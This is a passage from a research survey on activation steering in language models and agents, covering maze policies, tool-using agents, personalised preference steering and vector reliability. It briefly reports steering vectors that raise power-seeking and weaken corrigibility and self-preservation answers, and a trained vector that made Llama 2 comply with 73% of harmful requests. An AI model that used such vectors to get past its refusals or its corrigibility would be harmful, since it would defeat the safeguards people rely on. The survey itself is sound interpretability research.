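Each variant of a game needs its own unsteered baseline. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that unsteered models' choices depend on the size of the stake and on whether the opponent is a human or an AI. Some models offered more than half the stake, so such an offer isn't by itself a sign of steering.

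Sun and Zhang's fishing game could help distinguish altruism from a habit of writing larger numbers. A considerate player takes fewer fish, so an altruism vector should lower the number, while the habit should raise it. However, they report amounts only for the dictator, ultimatum and apology games, where generosity means a larger number.

The prisoner's dilemma allows a similar test of whether a steered model is responding to wording. Suppose the researcher raises the payoff for defecting alone from $5 to $9 and tells the model that the other player will cooperate. Defecting then produces $9 in total and cooperating produces $6, so a utilitarian defects. A player would cooperate only if they cared more than twice as much about the other player's payoff as about their own. If a steered model cooperates as often as it did when the payoff was $5, it is probably responding to the word "cooperate"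 more than to anyone's payoff.

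## Steering goals in agents that act over several steps

Researchers have to observe a system's actions over several steps to find out whether steering changes its goal. One of the earliest and clearest experiments used a small network rather than a language model.

### A network that looks for cheese

The network has 3.5 million parameters and solves mazes. It takes a small image of each maze as input, and at every step it moves one square or stays where it is. During training, researchers rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed in the top-right region. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

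Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple regression on three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, so cheese that looks close seems to attract the network. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

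About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values mark the position of the cheese. The researchers set a single number in one grid to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

A push in a fixed direction couldn't do this, because the walls force the network to turn differently at different squares. But the control was only partial. To measure it, the researchers took the direct route from the start to a target square and computed

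(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where pₖ is the probability of the correct move at step k. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a square ten moves away, a score of 0.647 means that the network walks there without a wrong move about 1% of the time, although it can still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either edit. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were the hardest to target.

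The edit probably changed the network's information about where the cheese is, not its goal. A further test supports this reading. When the researchers copied the 11 grids from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

Mini and colleagues also built steering vectors by subtracting one set of activations from another. Their "cheese" vector is the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it had no effect. Their "top-right" vector is the difference in activations between two versions of a maze whose reachable top-right points are at different heights. Adding it sent the network further into the corner, but subtracting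 it didn't keep the network away. Adding this vector comes closer to strengthening a goal, though it could instead work by making the network detect a corner further up.

### Goal-like answers in language models

Early work on language models steered dispositions that resemble goals. Panickssery and colleagues steered corrigibility, a preference for immediate reward, and self-preservation. For self-preservation, they used two-option questions on topics such as being shut down. The task ends once the model answers, so a model that chooses "I would accept being shut down" is not shut down and has no later step at which it could resist.

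*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* reports that two newer methods change answers to questions about advanced-AI risks more than contrastive activation addition does, and that their effects carry over better from one set of questions to another. But the paper still measures steering by the probability of the first token and another model's judgment of the text, so the stronger effects are not evidence that a steered model would act differently.

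Zou and colleagues steered agents in MACHIAVELLI, the text games that Han and colleagues later used. Steering against immorality and power-seeking made such acts less common. The games last for many scenes, so this is better evidence about behaviour than a shorter test would give. However, the benchmark adds up the harmful acts in a whole game, so an agent would get a better score without any planning if it avoided the nastiest-sounding option in every scene.

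### Five traits in a tool-using agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits that affect how an agent works: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

For each trait, Yap trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to distinguish prompts that call for the trait from prompts that discourage it. The steering vector adds up the features' directions, weighted by the probe:

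v = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Yap then gave the model 50 tasks, with up to five turns each. It could call tools to run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, it made no tool calls in 38% of the tasks, and 78% of its calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy vector at a dose of 2 lowered the average number of questions per task from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the average number of other calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At a dose of 5, the model stopped using tools.

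The table shows how each vector affected three measures at a dose of 2. The numbers are Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation.

| Vector | Tasks without a question to the user | Other tool calls | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 | +0.37 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.08 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk | +1.29 | +0.26 | −0.49 |
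| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 | +0.19 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, and Yap concludes that they mainly affect one tendency, to act independently rather than defer. The results for the autonomy, tool use and deference vectors fit this conclusion, because the model also took more actions of its own. The results for the persistence and risk vectors fit less well, because Yap describes them as suppressing questions without replacing them with other actions, and a task in which the model does nothing also counts as a task without a question.

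Two of the vectors had the opposite effect to what their names suggest. The persistence vector shortened the runs. Yap measures deference by the model's questions to the user, and the deference vector made the model ask fewer. The prompts for deference defined it partly as following instructions literally and not challenging them, and neither requires asking questions.

No two of Yap's vectors had a cosine above 0.09, so these shared effects don't have the same source as those in Xu and Sun's experiments, where the Kantian and utilitarian vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Most of Yap's vectors act at different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors act at the same layer and are nearly perpendicular. Some of the shared effect could come from steering disrupting the model's processing, since at a dose of 3 the tool-use vector was 12.8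 times the typical activation size by Yap's measure. Yap doesn't report a random-vector control, which would help test this explanation.

Disruption alone is unlikely to explain which tools the model chose. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its calls ran code, which it never did without steering. With the tool-use vector at a dose of 3, 88% of its calls were web searches. The vectors therefore differ in how they make the model act rather than in what it is trying to achieve. Yap counted tool calls and turns but didn't measure whether the model completed more tasks, so an agent that searches the web four times may be working harder toward the user's goal or may only be searching more.

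Adding the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt had a detectable effect, but adding it only while the model wrote its answer did not. Yap infers that this model decides while reading the prompt whether to ask or act.

### From chat to agents, and from one decision to the next

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing it on short chat answers. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether the same strength works when the model acts as an agent with tools and longer instructions. The vectors changed how readily the model refuses requests, not its goals, but whether the strength carries over is a question for any steering vector.

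Pinto steered each model at many doses in both settings and estimated the dose that produced half the full effect. The table covers the four models whose results for increasing refusals passed Pinto's checks. Dose units differ between models, so only the last column can be compared across models.

| Model | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as an agent | Agent dose relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
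| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

A dose that is moderate in chat can therefore be strong in an agent. The increase in Llama is the only clear one, however, and its confidence interval contains zero under a stricter rule about which doses to include. Pinto also shows that comparing chat and agents at a single dose is misleading. In each of the five cases that allowed the comparison, steering looked stronger in the agent at some doses and weaker at others. A failed attempt to steer an agent's goal could therefore be due only to the wrong dose.

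A correct first decision may not lead to a completed task. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steered models call a suitable tool, ask for missing information, or decline when no tool fits. On Qwen3-8B, steering with the principal direction scored 42.0% on this decision, compared with 40.5% for prompting, but only 16.3% on the follow-up, compared with 24.5% for prompting. Prompting also had the best follow-up score in the other two models. The benchmark tests how an agent uses tools to do what a user asks, so it provides little evidence about changing the agent's own goal, but its results show why studies of goals need to measure later actions as well as the first.

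### Redirecting the next move

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text version of a maze to compare a language model's actions with what it represents. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal square. At each step, it sees the whole grid but not its earlier moves or reasoning. It then reasons in text and chooses one of four moves.

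The gap in the title is the value the agent loses by not choosing the best move according to its own estimated beliefs and preferences:

R = maxₐ E[g(square reached by a)] − E[g(square reached by the chosen move)]

Here a is a possible move and g is the value of a square, which the researchers infer from the model's choices. E is the average over the agent's possible positions, weighted by the probabilities that probes find in the model's activations. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is at one square and a 30% chance that it is at another. Moving up would lead to a square worth 5 from the first position and 1 from the second, so its expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. Moving right would lead to squares worth 2 and 4 respectively, for an expected value of 2.6. If the agent moves right, the gap is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2.

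The average gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probes became worse at locating the agent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, so part of the gap may come from errors in g.

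The researchers then tried to change the next move by editing the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning.

| Edit | Model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a vector associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the state with that from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing the whole 12-token state | 20.8% |

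The targeted vector was no better than a random one. Replacing the whole state had a larger effect, so those activations have some influence on the move, but the simple edits didn't reproduce it. The researchers chose this site because a probe there could detect how settled the model's choice was, but the same activations don't necessarily determine which move it settles on.

The rest of the reasoning also stayed in place. A typical decision took about 1,500 tokens, and the preferred move had usually stopped changing by the halfway point. During the last steps, the model could still use information from all the earlier tokens, much as Xu and Sun's models probably needed to refer back to the instruction in the prompt.

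Changing the text was far more effective. The researchers inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched to that move when its confidence in its original move was below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was at least 95%.

These edits all targeted single moves rather than the agent's goal. A vector for "up" should make the agent go up from every square, while a vector for a new goal should make it go up from some squares and down from others. The study is therefore evidence that single moves are hard to steer at this site, but it does not show whether a vector could change the agent's destination.

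### Writing a state or biasing an output

An edit to a model's activations can produce the same answer either by changing information that the model goes on to use or by making that answer more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a task that distinguishes these two effects.

In a simplified version, the move "press" switches a lamp on or off, and "wait" leaves it as it is. The model has just written that the lamp is on. The researchers leave the word "on" in the text but edit the model's activations at that word to represent "off". The table shows what the model should write after the next move.

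| Next move | No edit | Edit changes the stored state to "off" | Edit makes the word "off" more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | off | on | off |
| Wait | on | off | off |

An edit that changes the lamp's stored state leads to different answers after two different moves, while an edit that favours a word leads to the same answer after both.

The real task had eight possible states and two sets of rules. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move, then edited one hidden part of the current state. The model's next answer followed from the edited state in 80% of cases under the first set of rules and 91% under the second, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, the answer usually changed as the rules required. Under the second set of rules, the model's answers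 still followed from the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps.

They then tested a common type of steering vector, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The tasks were putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. As a reference, they replaced the last prompt token's activations at the chosen layer and every later one with those from a correct demonstration. The table shows each edit's effect as a share of the reference's effect.

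| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at one layer only | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at its usual dose | 54% | 82% |

At their usual doses, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They worked without recreating the model's normal state at that layer during the task. In further tests, the researchers changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse, so at least part of that effect was to favour particular words.

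Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The correct state could also be spread over several layers or tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show that steering vectors in general only bias outputs.

A biased output can still affect many later steps. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning. The vector for the last layer mostly makes the answer more likely to begin with tokens such as "To" or "Step". A model that starts with "Step" will probably continue with a series of steps, so making one token more likely can change the whole answer. Similarly, if steering causes an agent to write "I must protect the guest", the agent may then act on that sentence.

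### What a changed goal would look like

Suppose researchers build a vector that should make the agent in the text maze go to a new square instead of its usual goal. If the agent reached that square once, this would be weak evidence that its goal had changed, because a preference for moving up and left could have the same result. Mazes where the new goal requires a different plan would give better evidence. The agent should fetch the key first if the new square is behind the locked door, even if the key is in the opposite direction, and leave the key alone if there is an open route.

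The researchers could also block a corridor after the agent has set off. An agent with the new goal should look for another route, while one with a bias toward certain moves will tend to keep walking into the wall. The agent with the new goal should also stop when it arrives, whereas the biased agent would keep moving.

Moving the target would test whether steering gives the agent a new goal or a false belief about where the target is. If the vector makes the agent seek a red square, the agent should follow the square when researchers move it. The edit in the cheese experiment marked a fixed position, so it would presumably still send the network to that position.

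Testing whether a steered goal persists is harder, because researchers usually add the vector at every token. The agent may behave consistently only because it is steered at every step. Researchers could remove the vector after a few moves to see whether the agent continues its plan, but the agent might then be following notes it wrote while the vector was active. To rule this out, they would have to remove those notes and keep some other form of memory. In Okcu and colleagues' setup, the agent has no memory between steps, so a goal could last only as long as the steering.

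The maze network passes part of this test, because the same edit produced different moves at different squares. None of the studies above of language-model agents checks whether a steered agent replans around an obstacle, follows a moving target, or stops when it has succeeded.

The same tests apply to moral goals. Suppose steering makes an agent at a front desk lie to a murderer about whether his target is in the building, and the murderer doesn't believe it. If the agent's goal is now to protect the target, it should call the police or lock the door. An agent that has only become more willing to lie would probably tell another lie.

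## Steering toward the preferences of individual users

In the experiments above, researchers chose what to steer the model toward. For a personal assistant, the target would have to come from the user, and researchers use "preference" to mean three different things a user might want.

Suppose a user asks where to take her mother for dinner on Friday, when she also has a deadline at work. She may like answers in short bullet points, a preference about style that an assistant can apply to any recommendation. She may like cheap restaurants, a taste in content that changes which restaurants it should suggest. She may also put family before work, a value that settles the conflict between the dinner and the deadline and so determines whether the assistant should tell her to go.

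Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steer style. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, steer taste in content, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, steer conflicting values. Two older studies are mainly about how to obtain a steering vector.

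### Training a vector on pairs of answers

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* with a weakness of mean-difference vectors. Panickssery and colleagues had computed theirs from activations at the letter of the chosen answer. In one of their questions, someone has found buried gold and asks whether to claim it secretly. Cao and colleagues ended the prompt with the letter for claiming it, added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold, so the activations at that letter may not represent wealth-seeking very well.

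Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation, trains the vector based on how probable whole answers become when it is applied. Each training example has a question q, an answer r⁺ that shows the desired behaviour and an answer r⁻ that shows the opposite. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start with a vector v of zeros. The model's own weights never change.
2. Take a small batch of examples and set d to 1 or −1 at random.
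3. Add d·v to the activations at one layer and measure how this changes the probability of each answer.
4. Adjust v to reduce the loss below, and go back to step 2.

For an answer r, the change in probability is

G(r) = log [P(r | q, with d·v added) / P(r | q)]

and the loss is

−log σ(dβ[G(r⁺) − G(r⁻)])

where β is a constant that controls how far the steered model may move from the original. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding v favours the wanted answer over the opposite one. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting v favours the opposite answer.

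Suppose β is 1, and adding v doubles the probability of the wanted answer and halves the probability of the opposite answer. The two values of G are then 0.69 and −0.69, so the loss is 0.22, compared with 0.69 for a vector of zeros. If subtracting v changes nothing, the loss for d = −1 is still 0.69, so training keeps adjusting the vector. A mean-difference vector isn't trained to have opposite effects when added and subtracted, so subtracting the loyalty vector from Gemma 4 could raise its loyalty score.

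The loss depends only on the gap between the two values of G. A vector that makes both answers less likely, with values of −1 and −3, has a lower loss than the one in the example. Training therefore makes the wanted answer more likely relative to its opposite, but not necessarily more likely than before.

The trained vectors had larger effects than mean-difference vectors. GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4, and they averaged 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the trained vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. A trained vector for complying with harmful requests made the model answer 73% of them, while a mean-difference vector had no effect. But Abootorabi and colleagues found with optimised value vectors that a vector can strongly affect its target without capturing how the target relates to other values.

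In the title of Cao and colleagues' paper, "personalized" means that a user could choose how strongly to apply a steering vector. They mainly targeted traits such as seeking power or wealth, and did not derive a vector from any individual's preferences.

### Inferring a preference from past text

*Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes steering a model toward a user's preferences based on their past text, so the user never has to state them. The method turns activations from that text into a steering direction, and it can choose among several candidate preferences instead of only two opposites.

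The argument for it treats the vector v as evidence about a hidden preference. Let θ* be what the user really wants and θ any alternative. A good vector makes θ* much more probable than every alternative:

P(θ | v) / P(θ* | v) ≤ ε

where ε is small. If the candidates are sport, science and cooking, and v gives them probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, then ε is about 0.02. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a vector brings the model's output closer to the ideal output for θ* than a vector that points to the wrong preference. If the ideal output has one clearly best answer, the steered model also ranks that answer first.

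The proof assumes that a long enough history identifies the user's preference almost with certainty, and this is the assumption that most needs testing. Someone who has often asked about budget hotels may be thrifty or may have been booking for an employer, and a longer history of the same kind would not show which. The proof also treats adding a vector as giving the model information, but a large enough vector can garble the model's output.

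Song and colleagues recommend steering for cases where a "rough" direction is enough, such as language style or topic. They tested it on topic and style in GPT-2 XL, Mistral 7B and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and report larger shifts than with mean-difference steering. A person's writing usually shows their favourite topic, but it may not show how they would choose between family and work.

### A slider for cheap or expensive

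Bo and colleagues let users set the preference themselves. They built vectors for five tastes that matter in planning trips, meals and gifts:

- budget or luxury
- touristy or hipster
- for children or for adults
- evening or morning
- Asian or American food

GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 example answers for each side, and the researchers took the steering vectors from probes trained on them.

They first tested the vectors without users, on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters and 30 real questions such as which restaurants are best in San Francisco. To score an answer, they used a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, e, and computed

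effect = cos(e, m₊) − cos(e, m₋)

For cost, m₊ is the average list for Yelp reviews of expensive places and m₋ is the average for reviews of cheap ones. In all five models, changing the dose moved the answers in the intended direction, up to a limit beyond which the text deteriorated. The score measures whether an answer resembles reviews of expensive places, not what the recommended restaurants charge.

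The researchers then added sentences stating a preference, such as "I am a night owl", to the questions. Stated preferences about cost significantly changed the answers of only one model, the larger Gemma 2, so they used that model in the user study. A chatbot steered toward luxury would be frustrating to use if it ignored requests for something cheap.

Fourteen people from the United States and Canada each rated their own tastes from 1 to 10, then used four chatbots, one for each of four planning tasks. One chatbot, Prompt, had no steering. In Select, the user set the steering strength on a slider that ran from −100 to 100. In Calibrate, the user compared pairs of answers before the conversation, and the program moved the strength toward the values that produced the preferred answers. If the two answers used strengths of −50 and 50, for instance, a slight preference for the second would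 move the first strength to 0. Learn adjusted the strength after every message, so a complaint that a gift was too expensive shifted the steering toward budget options.

| Chatbot | Correlation between dose and answers | Correlation between user's taste and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | no steering | 0.11 |
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Calibrate's answers matched users' tastes best, but its dose had almost no relation to those answers. Bo and colleagues explain that users corrected a bad calibration through their prompts. One participant ended up with a dose of −75, strongly toward budget, but kept asking for luxury gifts. If this was common, much of the match in Calibrate came from prompts, so the 0.59 correlation is weak evidence for steering. Select is better evidence, because both of its correlations were moderate. However, the significance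 tests seem to count every turn of a conversation as a separate observation, and the turns came from only 14 people.

Participants didn't rate any steered version significantly higher than Prompt on satisfaction, control or likelihood of using the chatbot again. They did expect the steered versions to remember their preferences better, but the study covered a single session and didn't test whether they would.

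Bo and colleagues also looked at each person's favourite, the chatbot they rated highest for likelihood of use, and report that it was always a steered one. Their own test casts doubt on this. The favourites beat Prompt on likelihood of use in 75% of comparisons, with a p-value of 0.07, which is what nine wins and three losses would produce. But a chatbot that lost to Prompt on that rating could not have been the person's favourite. The favourites did score significantly higher on satisfaction, but that comparison favours the steered chatbots because it sets each person's best of three versions against a single baseline.

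In interviews, some participants wanted the slider's control, while others preferred to let the system work out their tastes. One found it "judgy" when Learn displayed the preference it had inferred. Another pointed out that the slider's numbers might mean different things to the user and the chatbot.

Unlike an empty text box, the slider also shows users which preference matters for the task. Select's advantage over Prompt may partly come from this reminder. Researchers could test this by giving people the same slider but having it add a sentence such as "I prefer fairly expensive options" to the prompt.

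### Choosing between a career and the neighbours

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested advice on conflicts between values. In one of their 1,501 scenarios, someone has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but also organises medication deliveries for three older neighbours and looks after a sister's newborn twins in the evenings. The scenario ends with the question of what matters most.

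The users were real people, at least on paper. A sample of 959 Americans had completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 values, and the researchers selected 152 varied profiles. For each combination of profile and scenario, a language model rated how relevant each value was, with r equal to 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers multiplied this by u, the importance of the value to the person relative to that person's average:

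s = u × r

They then steered toward the two values with the highest s. Suppose a person's scores are 1.2 for achievement, 1.0 for self-direction, 0.1 for caring and 1.5 for tradition. If tradition is irrelevant to the residency and the other three values are fully relevant, s for tradition is 1.5 × 0 = 0, so they would steer toward achievement and self-direction.

Each value had one vector per layer, the principal direction of the differences between about 137 pairs of answers. The researchers added the two selected vectors together:

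h′ = h + α(v₁ + v₂)

Both vectors had a steering strength (α) of 1, with one applied at layers 15 to 20 and the other at layers 16 to 21. The vector for each value is the same for every user, so only the choice of values depends on the user. Someone who cares enormously about achievement gets the same steering strength as someone who cares about it a little more than average.

They compared this with prompts and with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. They trained the adapters on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation, the method that Cao and colleagues had adapted to train vectors. The table gives the correlation between the ranking of values in the answers and the person's own ranking, and a score from 1 to 5 for the logic of the advice. Language models supplied both ratings.

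| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B), match | Llama, logic | Qwen3 (8B), match | Qwen3, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.07 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.90 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 | 0.54 | 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 | 0.34 | 3.24 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.98 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 | 0.54 | 2.74 |
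| Adapters and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 | 0.59 | 3.30 |

Steering alone matched people's values much better than no personalisation, but not as well as a prompt containing the selected values. Adding steering to that prompt helped in Llama, but in Qwen it left the match unchanged and lowered the logic score by about 0.7 points. The researchers had tuned the steering less carefully for Qwen, which may explain some of the difference. Combining adapters with the prompt gave the best match in both models, although adapters alone did worse than steering in Qwen.

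The comparison with prompting is slightly unfair to steering, because the prompt also listed up to two relevant values that the person cared less about. In a separate test on Llama, removing that list lowered the prompt's match from 0.36 to 0.30. Steering may therefore do about as well as prompting in that model when both are given only the values to favour.

People whose values differ from those in the model's usual advice benefited less. In Qwen, steering alone achieved a match of 0.46 for people whose top value was concern for everyone, and 0.17 for those whose top value was dominance. With the prompt, the figures were 0.61 and 0.45. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default caution and concern for others are hard to steer against.

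Advice can also match a user's values better without weighing the conflict between values. For a person who valued achievement and self-direction, the unsteered model recommended staying at home. The steered model favoured the residency, but it discussed only career growth and never mentioned the neighbours or the twins. Such an answer can score as a good match because a rater will find a lot of emphasis on achievement and little on caring. But someone who ranks achievement above caring may still want advice that considers both.

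The study didn't ask people to rate any steered answers, and they might judge them differently from the models. People did rate answers from the prompt with selected values. On a scale from 1 to 6, they scored the selected values only 0.19 points higher in those answers than in unpersonalised ones.

### Why two vectors interfere

Adding v₁ and v₂ gives each value its intended dose only if the vectors are perpendicular. Let both have length 1 and a cosine of c. The push that the sum gives along v₁ is

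v₁ · (v₁ + v₂) = 1 + c

and the push along v₂ is the same. Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. Their sum is (1.6, 0.8), which pushes 1.6 along each vector when the researcher wanted 1. With v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), the sum is (0.4, 0.8), and the push along each is only 0.4.

One remedy is to remove from v₂ the part that lies along v₁. In both cases this leaves (0, 0.8), and the new sum is (1, 0.8).

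| Cosine | Push along v₁ and v₂, plain sum | Push along v₁ after the remedy | Push along v₂ after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The remedy corrects the push along v₁, but v₁ still pushes along v₂. When the two vectors partly oppose each other, that push cancels nearly all of the steering toward the second preference. Multiplying both original vectors by 1/(1 + c), where c is the cosine between them, would restore both pushes. For a cosine of −0.6, the factor is 2.5 and the edit would be more than twice as long as either original vector, which makes garbled text more likely.

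A person can rank two conflicting values highly, so the steering vectors for those values may oppose each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that such vectors may partly cancel.

When Cao and colleagues added their power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together, the power-seeking rating rose from 2.38 with its own vector to 2.67 with both, and the wealth-seeking rating rose from 1.89 to 2.30. They describe this as synergy, but it may also reflect overlap between the vectors. The example predicts such increases when the cosine is positive, because each vector then steers partly in the other's direction. Measuring how much the wealth-seeking vector alone raises the power-seeking rating would help distinguish the two explanations.

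### Up to four styles at once

Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations more systematically, using 36 stylistic preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed each vector as the mean difference in activations between answers with and without the style, and tuned its layer and steering strength separately.

Even single vectors varied a lot in how well they worked. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone were among the easiest styles to steer toward in both models, while rhyme, screenplays and conditional sentences were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues note that the hard styles affect some parts of a text more than others. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but steering applies the same vector to every token.

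Many styles also weakened when the researchers moved from short general questions to two practical tasks, summarising documents and writing emails. The drop was more common in summaries, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred badly in both models, but the tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may be due to scoring, since the practical tasks used a different judge and scale.

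Subbiah and colleagues compared several ways of adding vectors to combine styles. The table shows the results for two styles at once on the original short questions. Both scores range from 0 to 100, and the researchers wanted a coherence score of at least 75.

| Method | Qwen, style | Qwen, coherence | Llama, style | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 47 | 37 | 57 | 56 |
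| Add at different layers | 50 | 41 | 53 | 48 |
| Average, with separately tuned doses | 45 | 48 | 52 | 65 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 37 | 97 | 46 | 95 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56 | 76 | 49 | 88 |

Every method expressed the styles 16 to 40 points less strongly than single vectors did. Removing the overlap did not prevent the loss, so overlap probably isn't the only problem. This test was limited, however, because the researchers could remove the overlap only when both vectors had the same best layer. Otherwise, they added the vectors at different layers.

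The two equal-length averages kept the text coherent. Both rescale all the vectors to length 1, average them and multiply the result by a shared dose. If n of these vectors are perpendicular, their average has a component of only 1/n along each one and a total length of 1/√n. With four perpendicular vectors, each style gets a quarter of the shared dose, and the total length of the edit is half the dose.

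This fits the results when Subbiah and colleagues added more styles to the summaries and emails. Under the equal-length averages, coherence rose but the styles became weaker. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2, where negative scores mean the text fails to follow the requested styles. The researchers did not raise the shared dose as they added vectors, so a higher dose might make the styles stronger again. They also took the four styles from sets designed to go together, which makes the test easier than one with conflicting preferences.

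The studies of taste and values set tighter limits on how much they steered at once. Bo and colleagues steered one taste at a time in their user study to keep the model stable. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that adding more than two value vectors tended to dilute each one and make the text less coherent, so only two values from a 19-value profile could affect any single answer.

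## How reliable the vectors are and what else they change

Combining vectors weakens them, and even a single vector fails on some questions. It can raise a model's average score while leaving many answers unchanged and moving others in the wrong direction. It can also change behaviour that has little to do with the trait it is named after, such as how often the model refuses requests.

### Questions on which steering backfires

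*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked at how steering affects answers to individual questions. It used contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality and opinions. The models were the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, both now old.

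For each question, they computed

m = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the opposite answer

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They measured m at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector does the opposite of what its name suggests.

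Suppose a unit of dose raises m by 3 on six questions out of ten and lowers it by 2 on the other four. The average slope is (18 − 8)/10 = 1, so the vector looks successful even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on 40% of the questions. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with negative slopes on some questions for every behaviour and on almost half of the questions in several datasets.

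The answer format explains part of this variation. The researchers had balanced the training pairs so that the wanted answer was A as often as B. The vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was B in a dataset on corrigibility, and when it was A in one on self-awareness. In some datasets, the letter or the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large share of the variation, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

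The researchers also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but they had less effect on average. They carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to apply a theory it doesn't normally apply.

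### What predicts whether a vector will work

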